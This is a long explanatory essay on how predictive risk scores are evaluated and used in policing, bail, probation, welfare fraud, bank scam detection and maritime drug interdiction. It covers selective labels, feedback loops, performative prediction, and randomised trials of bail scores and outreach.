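Engineers have many methods to try to reduce differences between groups, by changing the training data, the way the model learns or the final decisions. In *A fairness‑focused approach to recidivism prediction*, Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of six such methods on data from COMPAS and from RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Combining methods from different stages generally worked better than using one alone, but it involved trade-offs with accuracy, and sometimes the corrections increased the differences they were supposed to reduce.

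Amsterdam left nationality and gender out of Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications staff should investigate. Tests showed that it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. Engineers reduced the gap in tests by giving some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the model in June 2025.

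When the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old data. If so, the correction had the same weakness as a calibrated score, which can become inaccurate when the population changes. The city ended the project after the pilot. Its officials had at least compared the errors for each group during a limited trial, rather than after they had begun routinely using the model to decide whom to investigate.

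## Outcomes that the intervention hides or changes

Analysts check a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. If an authority has acted on the forecasts, this comparison can mislead them in four ways:

- *Selective labels*: the decision hides the outcome. Nobody learns whether a man in prison would have burgled a house. ("Label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome.)
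- *Prevention*: the intervention stops an act that would otherwise have happened.
- *Self-fulfilment*: the intervention causes the outcome, or causes police to record more of it.
- *Adaptation*: people change their behaviour to avoid what the model looks for.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats hidden outcomes and changed outcomes as separate problems. An analyst who corrects for one can still get the other wrong.

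### Outcomes that nobody sees

D'Amour (2025) recalls in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that, as a graduate student, he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. He could look up whether applicants had repaid only if the company's loan officers had approved them. He could therefore test a stricter model, which would reject some of those applicants, but not a more lenient one, which would approve people the officers had rejected.

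*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a court detains a defendant, no one can observe whether he would have missed his trial or committed another crime if released, which are the outcomes that bail scores forecast.

Suppose that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 130 of them (18.6 per cent) offend. A model would release 650 of those 700, of whom 110 offended, and 150 people whom the judges detained. The rate among the model's 800 would be between 13.75 per cent, if none of those 150 offended, and 32.5 per cent, if all of them did. The judges' rate falls within that range, so the records are not enough to tell whether the model would do better.

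Analysts can narrow this range only by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that the recorded facts explain whose outcomes are missing, and that every kind of person has some chance of release. But a judge also sees how a defendant behaves in court, which the data may leave out. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even without such hidden information. For example, if judges detain everyone with a certain kind of record, there are no released people with that record to learn from. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes with experts' decisions in cases where the experts consistently agree. This works if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice,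 a model that copies it will look accurate.

At sea, the outcomes are missing for the opposite group, because boarding parties search flagged ships and nobody finds out what the others carried. The US Coast Guard can therefore calculate that 81 per cent of its interdictions found contraband, but not how many smugglers it missed. The Portuguese models used data only from ships that the navy had chosen to inspect, so their base rate of 14.8 per cent may not apply to other ships.

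Banks can learn more about outcomes, because many victims report frauds that the model missed. Payments that customers cancel after a warning are harder to classify, since some of them were probably legitimate.

### A sound model that looks wrong

Suppose a probation service estimates that each of 1,000 men has a 30 per cent chance of committing a serious offence within a year. If nobody intervened, 300 of them would offend, as forecast. But officers visit the men and arrange treatment, which halves the number who offend to 150, or 15 per cent.

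An analyst who doesn't know about the visits will conclude that the model's scores are twice the true risk. The result is about ten standard errors below the forecast, too far to look like chance. If she halves the scores and the service intervenes only above 20 per cent, a similar group of men will get no visits next year and 300 of them will offend, so she will double the scores again.

To decide whether to intervene, officials need the chance that a man will offend if they leave him alone, which is the *p* in the threshold formula. Their records show how often men offend after the intervention, and it is a mistake to use that rate as *p*. Staff were already supervising many of the offenders whose records the Ministry of Justice used to build its predictors. The scores therefore partly reflect the effects of that supervision and may understate the risk of withdrawing it.

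### A useless model that looks right

Extra scrutiny can have the opposite effect. Suppose that a police force puts 1,000 people on a list and forecasts that 30 per cent of them will offend, compared with 10 per cent of 1,000 people who are not on it. In fact, the two groups are equally likely to offend, but officers watch the listed people much more closely:

| | Listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
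| Forecast | 30% | 10% |
| Commit an offence | 400 | 400 |
| Share of offenders whom police catch | 75% | 25% |
| Arrested | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |

When arrests are the outcome, the model is perfectly calibrated and separates the groups well, although it provides no useful information about them. If the Metropolitan Police counted any conviction, even for theft, as a success for its V100 list, it would partly be measuring its own effort. Offences that victims report are a better test, because they depend less on where officers look.

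An intervention can also cause the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it expects him to default, which makes default more likely. A police list could also make the outcome it predicts more likely if it led to a man losing his housing.

The effects of prevention and scrutiny can cancel out in arrest records. If visits halve the number of offences while police catch twice as large a share of offenders, the number of arrests stays the same.

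The errors grow if police use their own arrests to decide whom to search next. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 6 per cent of Group A and 4 per cent of Group B carry drugs. Police begin by making 60 per cent of their searches in Group A, which matches its share of offenders. But 69 per cent of the people they catch will belong to Group A, because they searched that group more and it has more offenders. If they divide each later round of searches in proportion to the previous round's catches, the figure rises to 77 per cent and then to 84 per cent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The law professor Bernard Harcourt calls this a *ratchet effect* in his 2007 book *Against Prediction*.

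Ensign et al. (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a related result for software that chooses where police patrol. In their model, the software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of their true crime rates. Crimes that residents report weaken this feedback loop but do not remove it. Analysts can remove it by correcting the data, in essence by giving less weight to crimes that officers found in places where the software was already likely to send them.

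### People who adapt

Offenders learn where the authorities are looking. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) describes highly visible police operations in Fortaleza, Brazil, that lasted five and a half hours on average and at most eight. The police kept them short because offenders soon find out which streets to avoid.

Offenders may also switch to a different crime. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006) cites research which found that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell dramatically, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by proportionally more. A model that forecast only hijackings would have missed the rise in these other crimes.

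A group can also test a model before committing a crime. In a strategy that computer scientists call the "carnival booth", a terrorist group sends its members on harmless flights, then assigns the attack to one whom security staff never pick out. Similarly, fraudsters could test a bank's model with small payments, and smugglers could send an empty ship to see whether it is searched.

If smugglers learn that switching off AIS attracts attention, they may leave it on and falsify their position instead. The model's precision then falls, because a larger share of the ships that still switch it off have innocent reasons. Precision also falls if smugglers give up for fear of being caught. The boarding results look the same in both cases, and only checks on ships the model didn't flag could distinguish the two.

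### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the reply to 1954 papers by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and by Herbert Simon. Those papers showed that at least one possible forecast would come true even after people reacted to it, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

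The probation example would meet this condition if staff gave more help to men with higher scores, so that each percentage point of score cut the offending rate by half a point from its starting level of 30 per cent. A score of 30 per cent would then lead to a rate of 15 per cent, but a score of 20 per cent would lead to a rate of 20 per cent. If analysts updated the score each year to match the last result, it would go from 30 to 15, then 22.5, then 18.75, and eventually settle at 20. With the all-or-nothing threshold, no score matches the resulting rate, so the analyst can go on halving and doubling the score forever.

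Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning. They call a forecast *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data would not change it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error after people reacted to that other model.

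The model whose forecasts match the outcomes and the model with the lowest average error can be different, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose that 70 per cent of Type A prisoners and 30 per cent of Type B prisoners reoffend when nobody sees a score. Employers then start to use the scores, and a person's risk rises by two points for every ten points the score is above 50 and falls by two for every ten points below. The stable scores are 75 and 25 per cent, which match the actual rates they produce. But the model with the lowest average error, measured by the Brier score, gives 83 and 17 per cent. The actual rates are then 77 and 23 per cent, so its forecasts are too extreme. Its average error is still slightly smaller (0.183 instead of 0.188) because its scores make people more predictable, partly by causing more Type A prisoners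 to reoffend.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. An authority that rewards its analysts only for accuracy gives them a reason to steer.

A stable model can also mislead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. In the probation example, the forecast of 20 per cent is stable and calibrated, but it is a third lower than the risk if the men are left alone.

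The proof that retraining leads to a stable model needs several assumptions. Using the same model again must always have the same effect on the population. The error measure must be smooth and *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards steeply enough on either side of its lowest point. And people must not react too strongly. In symbols, retraining converges if

ε < γ/β,

where ε is how much the population changes when the model changes, γ is how sharply the error measure curves, and β is how much its slope depends on the data. In the probation example, ε is 0.5 and γ equals β, so each update halves the distance to 20 per cent.

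These assumptions are plausible for a probation service that adjusts its help gradually. They fit smugglers poorly, because smugglers remember how they were caught. A model that helped a navy catch them last year will not have the same effect when the navy uses it again.

### Harcourt's argument about total crime

Police often judge a profile by its *hit rate*, the share of searches that find something. Economists had argued that searching a higher-offending group more often is efficient, because its members respond by offending less until searches of every group are equally successful. Harcourt objects that the purpose of the police is to reduce crime, not to make successful searches. If the police have a fixed number of searches, searching one group more means searching others less, and people in those other groups may offend more. The effect on total crime depends on each group's *elasticity*,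 which is how strongly its offending responds to a change in policing.

In this invented example, Group A has 1,000 drivers, Group B has 4,000, and police can search 500 cars:

| | Random searches | Profiling, A responds weakly | Profiling, A responds strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A searched | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of B searched | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| A drivers with drugs | 100 | 90 | 50 |
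| B drivers with drugs | 200 | 240 | 240 |
| All drivers with drugs | 300 | 330 | 290 |
| Hit rate | 6.0% | 7.8% | 5.4% |

Profiling makes searches more successful but increases crime if Group A responds weakly, and it makes searches less successful but reduces crime if Group A responds strongly. A police chief who decided whether to profile by looking only at the hit rate would make the wrong choice in either case.

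The argument holds only if the number of searches is fixed, drivers know roughly how likely a search is, and the profiled group responds too weakly to offset the rise in offending among other drivers. Group size also matters, because a small rise in a large group can outweigh a large fall in a small one. Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, accepts the argument but notes the obvious exception that police looking for rapists should concentrate on men, since women would hardly start committing rape because police were ignoring them.

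Harcourt thinks that groups with higher offending rates are probably less responsive to policing, since whatever leads them to offend, such as a lack of legal work, also makes the risk of punishment matter less to them. He concedes in *Minority Report* (2011), however, that "we have no idea" how groups compare. *Understanding the Effects of Anti-Profiling Policies* (2010) studied New Jersey after a racial profiling scandal, when annual arrests of minorities for vehicle theft fell by an estimated 16 to 33 per cent. Vehicle theft then rose in areas where minorities lived, which suggests that offenders do respond to policing. But the study found no sign that minorities responded differently from everyone else, which counts against Harcourt's view. The evidence concerns race and one kind of crime, so it does not settle how people with high risk scores respond.

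Other critics accept Harcourt's arithmetic but not his conclusion. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a reply to Harcourt, argues that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, also faults the goal of maximising hits, and adds that people within a group are unlikely to respond alike, although Harcourt's simple model assumes they do. These criticisms are fair, but to minimise crime, police would need to know the elasticities, whereas they already record hit rates. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes work by the economist Nicola Persico showing that it can be efficient to make police monitor two groups equally even when one offends more.

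Barnes also notices a tension between Harcourt's two main arguments. The ratchet effect depends on people offending at much the same rate however often police search them, while the argument about total crime depends on that rate changing in response to searches. Harcourt presents the arguments as alternatives, meant to show that profiling fails whichever assumption is true.

The argument is weaker for payments. A bank's software scores every payment, so the bank can check one group of customers more closely without ignoring another. The argument applies better to the staff who phone customers, because their time is limited. If they called only older people, scammers would have a reason to turn to younger ones.

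### Recovering the missing outcomes

Authorities can recover some of what their interventions hide, though the options differ between practices:

| | Ships | Police lists | Reoffending scores | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of unflagged subjects | In port | No | Seldom needed | Yes, by phone |
| Random release of flagged subjects | No use | Near the cut-off | Near the threshold, for minor offences | Small sums, with a refund |
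| Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers | Yes | Between districts | Between judges | Between staff |
| Logging forecasts before acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random checks are the most direct way to find missed cases. Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* that only random searches allow a fair comparison of offending rates between groups, because any other pattern of policing may change those rates. On the high seas, a foreign warship usually cannot board a ship without one of the grounds in Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so customs officers in port would have to do most of the random checks.

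Windward's model rated 5,390 of the 5,488 ships bound for the United States as low-risk. Officers would need to search many of these ships to estimate how many were smuggling. If 1 per cent were, 100 random searches would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. If the searches did find nothing, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, or about 160 ships. Officers could learn more by searching a larger share of the ships just below the threshold, as long as they recorded each ship's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly.

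Random surveillance of people nobody suspects would be far too intrusive a way for police to test their list. Victim surveys can reveal some unrecorded crime without such surveillance. Probation services need random checks less, because people with low scores are mostly able to reoffend and the courts record many of those who do.

Releasing some people or payments at random reveals outcomes that detention or a hold would hide. A bank can let through a random sample of flagged payments and promise to refund any victim, but the payments should be small because the criminal keeps the money even after a refund. A lottery for detention is defensible only among people who are close to the threshold and whose forecast offence is minor. No authority should use one for a man who has texted his former partner that he will attack her. The men ranked just above and below the cut-off on the V100 list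 are a harder case, since they are suspects in violent crimes. But police cannot deal with everyone, and if the ranking gives little reason to prioritise the hundredth man over the hundred-and-first, choosing between them at random takes little protection away from women.

Researchers don't need to randomise cases if chance already assigns them to different officials. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 offend, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 offend. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases led to 75 more offenders, which suggests a rate of 37.5 per cent among defendants whom only the strict judge would detain.

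This assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* explains how such comparisons can fail when judges differ in how they interpret evidence, and not only in their thresholds. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem in 2017, proposed a test that avoids this difficulty. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 releases and removes the 200 with the highest scores. If fewer than 105 of the remaining 700 offended, the model has done better than the strict judge. Every outcome is known, although the lenient judge has screened out the 100 people who seemed most dangerous.

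In *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, Feigenberg and Miller compared Texas highway patrol troopers and found that those who searched more often were no less likely to find contraband in each search. The extra drivers they searched were therefore about as likely to be carrying contraband as the others, which suggests that troopers who searched less often missed many similar offenders. Feigenberg and Miller calculate that troopers could search all racial groups at the same rate and find more contraband without making more searches overall.

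An authority can also create such a comparison by giving a model's recommendations to staff in a random half of cases. D'Amour explains that researchers can then measure exactly how much the recommendations improve or worsen decisions, even with some outcomes missing. They can give only a range for how well the model would do if it made the decisions alone. The method assumes that a decision about one person does not affect anyone else's behaviour, so it cannot detect the displacement that worries Harcourt.

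Logging takes the least work of the remedies and is the least intrusive. Before acting, staff record the score, the model's version, the recommended action and their decision. A log does not reveal a missing outcome, but it prevents people from remembering only the forecasts that came true. If Windward published every ship it rated as moderate or high risk on a given day, outsiders could compare the whole list with later seizures, instead of hearing only about the *Arconian* after Spain had found the cocaine.

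A log could even help to check the judgments behind lethal strikes on boats, though the strikes often destroy the evidence of what a boat was carrying. The US military could apply its targeting criteria to boats that the Coast Guard is about to board, record how certain it is that each one carries drugs, and compare those estimates with what the boarding parties find.

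## Whether interventions based on forecasts reduce harm

Acting on a correct forecast can fail to make anyone safer. Suppose a probation service has time to visit 100 men and must choose between two groups of that size. In one group, 60 men will offend whether or not officers visit them. In the other, 30 will offend without visits and 15 with them. If the service uses a correct risk score to choose the group more likely to offend, it will visit the first group and prevent no offences, although visiting the second would have stopped 15 men from offending.

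Bail hearings raise the same problem. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants by how they would behave under each decision a judge could make. Some would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, a deposit required for release. Some would offend either way, some only without bail, and a few only because of it. A risk score cannot distinguish defendants whom bail would stop from those who would offend either way, because both groups offend when released without bail.

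To measure benefit, researchers therefore have to compare people who faced an intervention with similar people who did not.

### Police lists in Chicago and Los Angeles

In 2013 Chicago police piloted the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of gun violence. Local commanders received the names and were supposed to intervene before anyone got hurt. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put Into Practice* (2016). They matched the listed people with unlisted people who had similar records and compared the two groups on five measures related to gun violence. They also checked whether the city's homicide trend had changed.

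Listed people were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for shootings. The homicide trend did not change. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects after shootings. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Individuals*, a summary of the study, adds that officers may have watched listed people more closely.

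Matching cannot remove differences that aren't in the records, and 426 people are too few to reveal a small effect or to change the trend in a city with more than 400 homicides a year. The study also tested the list together with commanders' use of it, and commanders often did little with it. Hollywood told ABC7 Chicago that nobody should expect many results "if you just hand out a list". The study is therefore better evidence against circulating names without a plan than against the model.

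The police replied that the researchers had evaluated "a very early version", according to a statement quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database. Later versions covered far more people. Another article there reports that nearly 400,000 people had scores by July 2018, including everyone the police had arrested since August 2012, convicted or not. The model forecast whether someone would be a "party to violence", which the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) defines as the victim or the offender in a shooting, so a commander could not tell from a score whether someone needed protection or surveillance.

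The inspector general also criticised unreliable scores and poor training. The police had already dropped the list in November 2019, as the Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'* (2020) reported. The police had spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on the models.

The Los Angeles police began a programme called LASER in 2011. They gave people points for things including gang membership, parole and arrests with a handgun, and circulated bulletins about the highest scorers, whom they called chronic offenders. Each recent police contact added another point, so officers could raise someone's score by stopping them because of it.

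*Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (Uchida and Swatt, 2013) compared small districts over time and found that gun crime fell in those that received the whole programme, which Uchida had helped to design. Besides targeting people it labelled chronic offenders, LASER sent extra patrols to places with a lot of gun crime. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, that tactic has some of the strongest evidence in criminology, so the patrols alone could explain much of the fall. In March 2019 the inspector general for the Los Angeles police reported that 44 per cent of the chronic offenders had one arrest for violent crime or none, and could not establish whether the programme worked. The department ended the programme the following month.

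### Bail scores on paper and in court

The most optimistic estimate for bail comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used a model trained on more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes of detained defendants partly by comparing lenient and strict judges. They estimated that if detention had been based on the model's predictions, failures to appear could have fallen by up to 25 per cent without more detentions, or detentions by up to 42 per cent without more failures to appear. The judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk.

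The simulation did not need to test whether detention prevents missed hearings, because a defendant in jail cannot skip one. But it replaced the judges' decisions with the model's, whereas judges in real courts receive a score and then decide for themselves.

Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used more than a million criminal cases to study what followed. Judges changed the kind of bail they set but released only slightly more people, and they gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes rose a little. Other things in Kentucky also changed during those years, so the comparison cannot prove that the law caused every difference.

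Studies elsewhere found similar results. A report for the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found that scores had little effect on incarceration, although following them would have meant less of it for many defendants, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed them. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared defendants just before and just after a large Texas county introduced a score overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but the effect disappeared within two months.

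### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants using their age and criminal history. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official deciding on bail saw the score only if the case number ended in an even digit (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Staff numbered cases in order of arrival, so chance determined which group a case fell into.

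*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The score influenced officials. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, officials released 45 per cent without a deposit when they saw the score and 58 per cent when they did not. But 28 per cent of defendants in the group whose scores officials saw committed a recorded new offence, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

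They offer two likely explanations. The first is that the PSA may not have ranked people well in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail itself may deter very few people. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it. If officials change their decision for 13 defendants in every 100, and bail deters 5 per cent of those 13, it prevents less than one offence per 100 defendants, so even a much better score could have achieved little.

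The trial cannot rule out a modest effect. An interim dataset had about 950 defendants in each group, and with groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of four percentage points. In January 2020, before this question was settled, the county began supplying the score in all eligible cases where the defendant was in custody, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

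*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest published analysis, uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. It counts a decision as a mistake if it set bail for someone who would not have offended, or released without bail someone who did. Officials made mistakes about as often with the score as without it. Following the score automatically would have led to more needless bail orders. Officials did clearly better than the score alone if one needless bail order counts for at least 1.78 times as much as one offence after release. Below that ratio, it is unclear from the data which is better. A large language model also did worse than the officials, but that result dates from October 2024 or earlier, and newer models might do better.

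Utah's judges, unlike Dane County's, were harsher than the PSA's recommendations. They decided on papers, without a hearing. Imai and colleagues report that, in a trial of 9,855 cases, judges released 18.3 per cent of defendants without bail when they lacked the score and 23.6 per cent when they had it. Combining the rearrest rates for each kind of decision gives a two-year rearrest rate of about 16 per cent in the group without scores and 17 per cent in the group with them. Chance could easily explain that difference, though a rise of two points is also possible. If bail does serious harm to people who cannot pay, sparing about 5 in every 100 defendants from it is a real benefit, even if it prevents no crime.

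The two trials show that the same score can push officials in opposite directions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond differently to scores. Such differences can change the effect a trial measures, so a county cannot assume that another county's result will hold for its own judges.

### Payments and ships

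Banks could run good trials cheaply because they handle so many payments, but published figures mostly cover how much fraud they stopped. *Scam Prevention, Detection and Response by the Four Major Banks* (Australian Securities and Investments Commission, 2023) found that Australia's largest banks stopped only about 13 per cent of scam payments. The regulator's review had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much harm is prevented by holding a payment or warning the customer.

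A 2019 Virginia Tech evaluation of BankSafe, a training course from the American seniors' organisation AARP, compared trained bank employees with untrained ones. The trained employees protected sixteen times as much of their older customers' money. The result depends on the incidents that employees reported, and it concerns training rather than a risk score. It also does not show how many genuine payments staff delayed.

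That burden can determine whether a hold is worthwhile, as the invented payment model shows. If every payment is for £1,000 and a mistaken hold costs £20, as before, the model's 9,990 mistaken holds cost £199,800. If calls persuade half of the deceived customers not to pay, the 800 correct holds gain £392,000. If they persuade only a quarter, the model's precision is unchanged but the gain falls to £192,000, and the bank would have done less harm by letting every payment through.

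A bank could measure how well its warnings persuade customers and still warn everyone it flags. It could phone a random half of flagged customers, show the others a warning on screen, and compare how many in each group later report a scam. It should also count the customers in each group who were making genuine payments but gave up or complained.

No comparable study of vessel scoring seems to exist. Seizures show that some flagged ships carried drugs, but smugglers can send another ship, so just as much cocaine may still reach buyers. A navy could at least test whether a model helps crews find more offences by letting it choose patrol areas in randomly chosen weeks, letting officers choose them in the others, and comparing the offences found per day at sea.

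### Whether officials override the right scores

Authorities often defend risk scores by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review protects people only if staff reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

Dane County's officials went against about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, usually to be more lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that these overrides were not necessarily correct. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied individual judges elsewhere and found that 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

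A court that records overrides and their outcomes could learn which judges are in that 10 per cent and what they notice. If it forbade overrides, it would lose the benefit of what those judges know.

Judges sometimes override risk scores because they have other aims, rather than because of bad forecasts. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing for serious crimes in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason is that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores. A judge may reasonably think that youth makes a person less blameworthy even though it makes reoffending more likely.

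Other overrides are harder to defend because they can bring back the unequal treatment that a common score is meant to prevent. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black.

The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. Sometimes an agency makes this its policy. Laperruque quotes Bennie Thompson, a member of Congress, who said that officials at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had told his staff or colleagues that an officer could treat a face recognition app's match as "definitive" and ignore a birth certificate showing that the person is American. A face match is an identification, not a forecast, but a rule like this removes the review that could catch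 a mistake in either.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He wants agencies to show that human review works before they rely on it. This is reasonable because agencies can test it by giving staff cases with known errors.

### The officer and the ELITE lead

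An ICE officer told an Oregon court that he did not know what data lay behind a raid. He was using ELITE, a tool made by Palantir. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services.

The officer, known in court as JB, knew that the tool made mistakes. "The app could say 100%, and it's wrong," he testified, according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*. But knowing that the tool can be wrong does not help an officer decide which leads to reject. For that he would need details such as whether an address came from last month's medical form or from a form filled in six years ago.

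The map also did not reliably show who could lawfully be deported. It showed people with an "immigration nexus", which another officer said could mean any past contact with immigration officials, so it could include a naturalised citizen.

Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction in February 2026. He concluded that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that ICE had made unlawful arrests without warrants, because officers had not properly assessed whether each person was likely to escape before they could get one. Even a perfect score for where someone lives would not have justified the arrests, because it cannot replace the individual assessment the law required.

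### The argument against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) makes a broader case against systems that forecast a person's future with machine learning and base decisions about that person on the forecast, an approach it calls *predictive optimisation*. The paper examines eight such systems and describes seven recurring flaws. Four are problems of measurement: the data record the wrong outcome, the population changes, errors fall unequally on different groups, and people adapt. The other three are that accurate forecasts need not produce good decisions, that people's lives are hard to predict by any method, and that the people affected struggle to contest the result.

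Developers usually justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws undermine these claims, and that technical repairs rarely remove the flaws. They therefore place the burden of proof on whoever wants to use such a system. Their definition of these systems excludes simple points-based tools such as the PSA, but most of the argument applies to those too. It applies less to predictions of hidden cargo, because a search can reveal the cargo.

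Defenders of scores reply that officials will make forecasts anyway. A judge who refuses bail because a defendant seems dangerous is also predicting what the defendant will do, but without recording how or checking the results. Advocates quoted in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision-making* say that scores are more transparent, consistent and accurate than a judge's intuition. Good evidence supports the claim about accuracy. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of human behaviour and health and found that formal methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than expert judgement, although the two did about equally well in many studies.

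This reply is a strong argument against simply returning decisions to unaided officials. But better forecasts are only part of a better decision. In Dane County, officials made fewer needless bail orders than they would have by following the score, so the general finding cannot replace a local trial.

People who argue for or against acting on forecasts can overlook interventions that need none. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates in New York City by 13 per cent and that text-message reminders reduced them by 21 per cent. A court can send reminders to every defendant, so it should try them before it tries to predict who will miss a hearing. It needs those predictions only for interventions that are too expensive or too harmful to apply to everyone.

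### Using forecasts to offer help

Voluntary help does little harm when the forecast is wrong, but agencies still have to show that it works.

Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, tested whether acting on forecasts reduces harm in Johnson County, Kansas. Their model used jail, police, ambulance and health records to forecast who would return to jail within a year. In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest returned, a 12 per cent improvement over ranking people by how often they had been in jail the previous year.

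From May 2019 the county's mental health centre contacted about 100 people a month, first by phone and then by knocking on the door. The researchers assigned people at random to outreach or a control group and divided them into three levels of risk. Outreach staff did not know anyone's level. The researchers had worried that people at the highest risk might need more help than a phone call could bring, but this group benefited most:

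| Within a year, highest-risk group | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the centre's services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into the county jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in the county jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect. The increase in the use of services is therefore convincing, but the figures for crime are only suggestive. The group had just 508 people. The pandemic also interrupted the trial, with letters replacing visits and police taking fewer people to jail.

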